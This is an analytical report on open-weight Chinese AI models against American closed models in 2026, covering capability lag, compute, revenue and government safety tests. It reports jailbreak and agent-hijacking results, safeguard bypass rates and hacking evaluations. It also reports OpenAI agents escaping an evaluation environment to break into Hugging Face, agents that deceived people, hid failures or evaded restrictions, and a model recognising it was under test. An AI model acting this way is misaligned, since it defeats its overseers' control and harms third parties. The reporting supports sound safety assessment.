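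OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can respond to a new competitor faster than steelmakers could. A few days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Intelligence Index, and Google released the fast and efficient Gemini 3.6 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* scores Opus 5 at 51 and K3 at 44 on a later, harder version of the index. Opus 5 cost $1.10 per task at its lowest effort setting, compared with $2.00 for K3, though Opus 5 presumably scored below 51 at that setting.

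Some commentators have guessed that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such occasions. Taboga found no public evidence of this, and Anthropic must have trained Opus 5 well before K3 appeared. Either way, K3 was among the top three only briefly.

### K3.1 Pro and the best open models in December 2026

On October 23, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a better model than K3. It charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than for K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is K3 with much more computing power used in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work.

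The extra training helped a lot with agent tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro solved 67% of the problems on a test of command-line work, compared with 13% for K3. Its scores rose only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and from 23% to 25% on a physics test. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38% on scientific computing tasks, far below Claude Opus 5.5 (63%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (68%).

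송 (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task as K3.1 Pro, a bigger gap than the one between Sol and K3. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model cost $2.11 per task, slightly more than the $2.00 listed for K3. If both figures come from the same version of the tests, K3.1 Pro used about 60% more tokens than K3, which cancelled out the price cut.

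Scores on the Intelligence Index show how the gap between open and closed models changed during the year. Artificial Analysis revised the index several times, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Time in 2026 | Best open model | Score | Leading closed model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54 | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 6 |
| July 17 | Kimi K3 | 57 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 3 |
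| After the release of Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | 44 | Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 7 |
| October 23 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 3 |
| December 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46–47 | Several | about 58 | 11–12 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the October scores from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the December scores from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Moonshot's models count as open in the July and October rows, although their weights came out about two weeks later.

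The gap was smallest just after Moonshot released a model and grew again when American developers released theirs. Comparisons made on a Chinese model's release day get the most press coverage, but they make the gap look smaller than it usually is. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the second-best model on the index. Artificial Analysis found that Astra and a related model, Sol, also offered most of the best combinations of score and cost per task. A buyer who wanted the best results for a given budget would often have chosen OpenAI over the open models.

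K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in late November. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives it 341 points on a separate measure, the Progress Index, followed by Tencent's Hy4 (327), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (324) and GLM-5.3 (323). Five more developers had models that scored between 318 and 322. Most of these models cost much less than K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's listed price was about an eighth as high. A buyer with undemanding work can therefore expect plenty of cheap models even if several of these developers leave the market.

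### How many months behind

People who estimate the gap in months can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the follower's current one. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to match the leaders' best current model. The forward-looking lag is usually harder to estimate because it requires a forecast.

scaling01 estimated K3's backward-looking lag from two different indexes. On the Intelligence Index, the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

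Epoch's index estimates a single ability for each model from all its benchmark results. In simplified form, a model with ability *C* is expected to score

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D*, where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The method finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the published scores, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than one on an easy benchmark. This hurt K3 because of its weak performance in mathematics. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short coding problems, where K3 was strong.

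scaling01 prefers Epoch's index as a measure of general ability and describes the other as a measure of everyday usefulness. For the question of whether customers will leave, usefulness is closer to what matters. A business that wants an agent to fix software can ignore K3's trouble with research mathematics, so the lag it faces may be closer to two months than five, at least just after a release.

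scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, after about 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 10.6 months. The projection assumes that Moonshot keeps improving at the same rate. Longer extrapolations are much less useful. If trends continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but would never catch up on Epoch's index.

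More recent evidence also suggests a lag of a few months. EconoTimes reported in December that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model on the Progress Index. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach Fable 5's level. The two companies were matching different models, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot is faster than Amazon, but Amazon wasn't at the frontier despite having far more money than Moonshot.

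The lag in research may be longer than any of these figures, because developers have finished models they haven't released. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suggests that American developers' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap. If so, the testing takes up a significant part of the time in which a new model has no cheap rival, which puts the developer at a commercial disadvantage even when the testing requires no extra spending.

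### The compute gap

Whether the lag stays this short depends largely on computing power. Epoch AI thinks companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, as many Chinese developers have, probably can't compete fully at the frontier, even with distillation.

Better ideas could help the followers, but the leaders have good researchers too, and can run more experiments to test their ideas. Copying a rival's ideas takes time, because even a company that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months for its own training run. The leaders can also copy the followers, which is especially easy when the followers publish their work. Moonshot says K3's design gets 2.5 times as much ability from the same computing power as K2's. That could turn a tenfold disadvantage into a fourfold one, but Moonshot published the design, so Anthropic and OpenAI can now use whatever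 they didn't already know.

In April, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap hadn't changed much and said this was why the lag had stayed roughly constant. It thought the gap might widen over the next two or three years as American companies built enormous data centers and export controls limited China's supply of chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. Smuggled chips, rented capacity abroad and better Chinese chips could help narrow the compute gap.

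By late November, EconoTimes had reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. These are forecasts from a minor news outlet, but if they are right, the next open models will compete with American models two or three generations newer than the ones K3 competed with.

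### Developers that keep their best models closed

The climb could also end because developers stop giving away their best models. Meta did more than any other American company to popularize open weights with Llama, but Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* reports that the company didn't release the weights of Muse Spark. Meta now charges as much for its newer Muse Wonder as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. Epoch AI noted in April that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

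Alibaba has also released more models first, or only, through its own API, but it still publishes large ones. It previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 three days after K3 came out, and by late November people could download a model of that size.

Licenses have become stricter too. Anyone may sell R1 under the MIT License, but K2.6's license requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro under its own license. DeepSeek, by contrast, has moved toward more permissive terms. However, EconoTimes reported in December on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers by how they compare with the strongest open and frontier models. Under the document, DeepSeek can publish the weights of models in one tier under certain conditions, which suggests that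 it might keep some future models closed.

A developer might do this to stop other companies from selling a model it paid to train. By late November, at least 17 other companies were offering to run Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. A model near the frontier costs more to train and could earn more if its developer were the only seller. But companies also change their minds. Baidu, the Chinese search company, favored closed models until R1's success persuaded it to release ERNIE 4.5 openly.

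Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which limit what pharmaceutical companies can charge for older medicines and push them to develop new ones. He argues that if the best models became closed, a few developers could raise their prices.

Closing the weights would be only limited help to Anthropic and OpenAI, because Alibaba and Moonshot could still sell closed models cheaply, as xAI and Meta did in July. It would end competition between hosts of the same model, but developers would still compete with each other on price.

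## How safe the cheaper models are in tests

The last step in the argument is that the models taking work from Claude and GPT are less safe. American and British government tests mostly support this for the leading Chinese open-weight models, especially on hacking tasks. But the gap varies widely between developers, and the best Chinese model tested in 2026 resisted some attacks that had easily defeated DeepSeek's models a year earlier.

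Most of these tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### DeepSeek's models in 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's service.

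A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. In one test with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models on requests for help with phishing, malware and the like.

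CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The US government had an interest in these results, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented as proof that "American AI dominates." But a gap of 94% to 8% is too large to blame on a slightly unfair choice of questions, and CAISI later published much better results for another Chinese developer. The American group also included gpt-oss, which anyone can download, so open weights alone probably don't explain the difference.

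Testing has been patchy since then. In December 2025, CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 40% of the problems on one hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. The report also covered censorship and adoption, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only ability and cost. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Companies that adopted R1 in early 2025 therefore did not have those results.

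### GLM-5.2 and the limits of refusals

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of these reports on safeguards, and its findings are mixed. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried them with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

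GLM-5.2 also did well against hijacking. CAISI tried 31 public attacks that hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. When an automated system kept devising new attacks, it held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the American closed ones.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to depend more on how someone describes the work than on what the work can do, and an attacker can describe it innocently. This is a hard problem for any developer, because defenders also write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is.

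In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so we can't tell how much the answers would help someone trying to make a weapon.

In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters on, while the Chinese models ran without any added filters. That comparison is fair for a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it as is, but less fair for one that rents the model from a host with its own protections. Anzen Research's audit of Kimi K3 found that some refusals came from the host's filter rather than the model. Anzen's measures of misaligned behavior and persuasion also changed several-fold between two configurations. K3 nearly always recognized that it was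 being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Hacking ability

A model that never refuses is much more dangerous if it's also good at hacking. The governments' estimates of how far the open models trail the best closed ones are fairly consistent:

| Model | Ability tested | Tester | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | CAISI | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 |
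| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | UK AISI | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 |

The British figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports that leading open-weight models had trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but this barely slowed the testers.

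*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. Breaking into it fully takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

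K3 did worse at the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. It built no such exploit for any of the 41 browser flaws in the test, while the strongest American models built them for an average of 20. But the testers had turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the work. K3 may therefore be more useful to an attacker who can't get past the American models' filters, despite its lower scores.

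Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to the company's *GLM-5.3* page, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its hacking ability grew faster than expected during later training. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports two other sets of results. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The security firm Irregular found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical. GLM-5.3 may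 be nearly as good as the leading models at writing an exploit but much worse at completing a long attack.

Low prices help attackers too. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, but the extra attempts would help little if the model always got stuck at the same step.

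### Why the safeguards are weak

The simplest explanation is that the developers did little safety work. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases from nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine of those releases had published safety test results at launch, and another 16 got them later, after a median delay of 42 days. The developers may have run tests they didn't publish, and a list this long probably includes many minor versions. Still, only three of the nine documents published at launch covered the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

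These companies have promised to do more. Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and DeepSeek was among 17 Chinese companies that made similar pledges that December. A Chinese government framework from September 2026 discusses models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, but sets no mandatory limits for the most powerful models.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that this appeared to be the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks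 and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but a downloaded copy includes only the training.

The training doesn't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the tests. But Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

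Distillation may be another cause. If a company copying Claude asks it only about coding and mathematics, Claude has no reason to refuse. The company then trains its own model on thousands of helpful answers and no refusals.

Besides Anthropic's own tests, two published experiments suggest that copying can weaken safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. The Llama model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before this training and 16% afterwards, even though the examples were harmless. Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that a Llama model DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs was less safe than the original Llama. This result is harder to interpret because R1 had weak safeguards, and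 the Llama model may have learned unsafe behavior from it.

A developer can add safety training after copying a model, though. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If they were right, GLM-5.2 is a copied model that still refuses most openly malicious requests. Distillation can explain why a new student model has weak safeguards, but it explains much less about why its developer releases it without strengthening them.

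Distillation might limit some dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may explain K3's poor results on exploits. The American models' safeguards could have kept the most useful hacking examples out of K3's training data, but this is only a guess.

The third cause is that anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, however careful its developer was. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

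### How open models could be safer

Because people can remove a model's refusals, a developer deciding whether to publish its weights needs to know what the model could do once its refusals are gone. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues describe training the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but not by enough to change much.

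This is a sensible test, and any developer of open models could run it. Its main weakness is that the weights stay public while training methods improve, so by 2027 someone may be able to make the model more dangerous than OpenAI's researchers could in 2025.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering didn't reduce their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. They were also small compared with Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters.

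Filtering looks less promising for hacking. Knowledge about dangerous biological viruses is a fairly separate subject, but much of the knowledge needed to fix software is also useful for breaking it. GLM-5.3's gains are another reason for doubt, since they came from later training on an unchanged base model.

Open weights also help safety researchers. UK AISI has a team whose work depends partly on access to model weights. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Anzen Research published all the logs from its audit of K3. Outsiders need Anthropic's or OpenAI's cooperation to study Claude or GPT this closely.

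### Incidents involving closed models

Some of the worst known incidents involved safety-focused developers' own models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from an environment the company was using to evaluate them. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, uses the case to argue that closed models aren't inherently safer.

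Anthropic has disclosed four incidents involving Claude during hacking evaluations. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then a fourth among records the first search had missed. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

By contrast, Reuters found no evidence that any agents using Chinese models had escaped their operators' control, though it identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which such agents deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. This comparison probably makes the Chinese models look better than they are. Anthropic found its incidents because it keeps records and searched them, while a company running downloaded weights may do neither. More capable agents are also more likely to escape.

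Even so, these incidents weaken the claim that the world is safer whenever Anthropic or OpenAI wins a customer from Z.ai. Filters that stop customers from misusing Claude don't prevent harm from Anthropic's own tests when those are badly contained.

### Availability and market share

Harm from deliberate misuse depends mostly on the best model people can get without effective safeguards, whatever its market share, because an attacker needs only one copy. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, yet in 2026 it released what was then the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

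For the same reason, another open model at GLM-5.2's level would add little to the danger from hacking, even if it won thousands of customers. K3 added more because it was better than any open model before it. Market share still affects the danger indirectly, because sales help pay for the next model.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the organizations it admitted found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, an open model, came out about four months later. If the next open model takes only two months to catch up, a restricted release will give defenders about half as much time, even if Anthropic loses no customers.

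Harm from careless deployment grows with market share, because it happens in ordinary use. Suppose that agents encounter hijacking attempts in a million jobs a year, and that 1% of the attempts succeed against a well-defended model, causing 10,000 hijackings. If a tenth of the jobs move to a model that is 12 times as likely to be hijacked, as R1-0528 was, the total rises to 21,000. If half of them move, it rises to 65,000.

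The increase would be much smaller if the work moved to GLM-5.2, which resisted every public attack CAISI tried. Businesses can also add their own filters and limit what an agent may do without approval. AT&T has engineers who can set up and maintain these safeguards, but a startup that switches to save money may not have them.

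## Anthropic and OpenAI under price competition: revenue and safety commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI earned far more in 2026 than in 2025, even though cheap models improved and many customers moved routine work to them. Anthropic's profit margin may have started to shrink, but the evidence is thin. Both companies have loosened safety commitments and cited competition as a reason. They seem to have been thinking mainly of other frontier developers. Anthropic made its biggest change while its revenue was growing extremely fast.

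### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

After R1 came out, some people expected much worse. In a Bloomberg interview in March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, questioned whether OpenAI could last, since it was spending $7 billion or $8 billion a year and its new competitor was free.

Anthropic made its detailed accounts public on October 26, 2026, when it filed an S-1, the prospectus for a company's first sale of shares in the United States. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion that quarter, up from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and 2.6 times as much as a year earlier.

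News reports often give annualized revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a year. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), counted a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI by July. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Third-quarter revenue of $26.8 billion is consistent with Todd's count, since it equals about $107 billion a year.

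Adding the two companies' revenues together hides a difference in accounting. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some sales made this way. Annualized figures can also be unreliable. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI reported about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Still, neither problem could make shrinking revenue look like such fast growth.

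Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster without cheap competitors. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Kimi K3, a cheaper competitor, came out in July. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) mostly attributes the slowdown to OpenAI and Anthropic's own models. He says that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that demand may be seasonal.

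That is one commentator's judgment, but the revenue figures make it plausible. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by $3.3 billion, while Moonshot was earning about $300 million a year in June, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Moonshot's revenue understates the sales its competitors lost to it, because a customer who stops spending $10 on Claude may spend only $1 on Kimi. But even if Anthropic had lost $10 for every dollar Moonshot earned, it would have lost $750 million a quarter, less than 5% of its third-quarter revenue. Moonshot has grown since June, and other Chinese developers and hosting companies would add to the loss.

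### Anthropic's profit and OpenAI's losses

Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents and made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, or 8% of revenue. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but Parekh explains that about $72.4 billion of this came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which cost Anthropic no cash.

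Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. This is not directly comparable with the 8% figure, because the adjusted measure leaves out some costs. The adjusted margin for the first half of the year was 10%, but the first quarter must have been much worse than the second, because Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter before adjustments. If the excluded costs were split evenly between those two quarters, the adjusted margin in the second was about 18%.

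A fall from 18% to 11% is consistent with price competition, and Anthropic began selling Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 in the third quarter. But extra spending on computing could also explain the fall, and the even split is only an assumption.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, though it fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) adds that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Cheap models explain little of the loss, since OpenAI would still have lost $900 million in the third quarter if it had charged twice as much and kept every customer. But a company that depends on investors to cover losses this large is more vulnerable if price competition makes them doubt that it will ever turn a profit.

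Investors don't seem to expect cheap models to ruin Anthropic. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened 34% above the offering price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. Investors can be wrong about AI, though, as they were when they sold Nvidia after R1's release.

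### What Anthropic's prospectus says about cheap rivals

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns that distillation could make Claude less distinctive and let competitors sell similar abilities for less, without Anthropic's safety controls. It also warns that stricter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks these risks are.

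About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from charges based on use, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Customers who pay this way can usually spend less as soon as they find something cheaper. But Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same customers had a year earlier. This average can hide departures. If ten customers start with equal spending, one leaves, and the other nine each spend ten times as much, retention is still 900%.

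Anthropic expects its growth to slow, possibly significantly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts its infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $90 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue came in at an annual rate of $67 billion. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it is in no immediate danger, but only a much larger business could support its commitments. Cheaper competitors could therefore hurt it badly by slowing its growth, even if they took none of its existing sales.

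### Why customers kept paying

Taboga's explanation is that customers buy a service, and the model is only one part of it. The service also includes software that instructs the model and handles its mistakes, tools the model can use, search systems for current information, computing capacity, and security and support guarantees. Claude Code, for example, combines a model with software that works with a programmer's files and controls what the model may do. A company that downloads Kimi K3 gets only the model, and even Moonshot ran out of computing capacity within days of K3's release.

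Customers also connect a model to their own systems, decide what it may access and write tests suited to its behavior, and they would have to redo much of this work to change models. Banks, hospitals and governments often need documented handling of their data and a company they can hold legally responsible. A downloaded model doesn't come with either. Taboga notes that every developer learns from its customers' corrections, which competitors can't easily buy.

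PitchBook, which sells research to investors, makes a similar case in its analyst note on Anthropic's S-1. It says that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, while switching costs last, and that businesses have built Claude Code deep into how they test and release software. But PitchBook puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at $2.5 billion, which was less than a fifth of Anthropic's total of about $14 billion when the company announced the figure in February 2026. Many API customers are much less tied to Claude, and customers of Vercel's gateway changed models readily.

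Growing demand probably protected revenue more than customer loyalty did. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, mostly because businesses adopted its models and Claude Code, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. When a market grows this fast, a developer can lose a customer's simple jobs and still earn more from that customer's new ones. If demand levels off, though, any work that moves to an open model will reduce revenue.

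Taboga's warning about companies that sell little besides the model applies unequally to the three leading safety-focused developers. Google is the least exposed because it also has search, advertising and cloud businesses. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and a new advertising business, but it loses far more money than Anthropic, which has fewer other businesses to fall back on.

The research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Anthropic in July. It expected the company to use its margins to fund new models that would extend its lead over closed and open competitors. That would work only as long as customers kept finding uses for better models, since the other protections, such as the scarcity of computing capacity, may not last. Taboga suggests that Chinese chipmakers could eventually ease that scarcity.

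### Price cuts and cheap models of their own

The leading developers have responded to cheap competitors by selling cheaper models themselves. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna), and Anthropic's models range from Fable down through Opus and Sonnet to Haiku.

OpenAI has cut prices more aggressively. In August it reduced Luna's price by 80%, so customers would have to buy five times as many tokens to keep Luna's revenue the same. Price changes, new models and demand for business products helped OpenAI's revenue recover in the third quarter, according to the Bloomberg report that 金融界 summarizes. OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled during the quarter, which suggests the cuts attracted new work, although the new models could have attracted it at the old prices.

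*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to cut prices. In its mathematical model, a developer sells to a company that builds an AI product, and a rival developer enters the market later. The more the company uses the first developer's model, the better it learns to work with that model, and the less it gains by switching. The first developer does better with a low price that encourages heavy use when this learning is strong, but charges a high price and accepts that the customer will leave when it is weak.

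Suppose a developer can earn $10 million from a customer this year at a high price and then lose the customer. At a lower price, it earns $6 million this year and another $6 million next year, because the customer stays once its staff have learned to use the model well. The lower price earns $2 million more over the two years. Xu and colleagues also find that this strategy works less well when customers can carry their experience over to another model. This is a serious problem for Anthropic and OpenAI if most skills in using AI agents apply to any good model.

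In August 2025, OpenAI also released gpt-oss, a free family of small, fast open-weight reasoning models that can run on consumer hardware. OpenAI earns nothing when someone else runs gpt-oss, but the models can keep some customers from adopting a Chinese alternative, and OpenAI can still sell those customers its larger models and tools. Taboga compares this to Microsoft's support for Linux. Google and Nvidia also publish open models, but he mentions none from Anthropic.

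OpenAI is clearly competing for the least profitable customers, whom incumbents in Christensen's account of disruption give up willingly. Anthropic competes mostly in the middle of the market, with cheaper versions of its strong models, and its prices are still too high for the simplest work.

### How much safeguards add to the price

If safety-focused developers charged more mainly because of their safeguards, careless developers would have a permanent cost advantage. The best measurements of what safeguards cost come from Anthropic's work on classifiers, smaller AI models that check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons.

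Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to check users' messages and another to check Claude's answers as it produced them. They found that the two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

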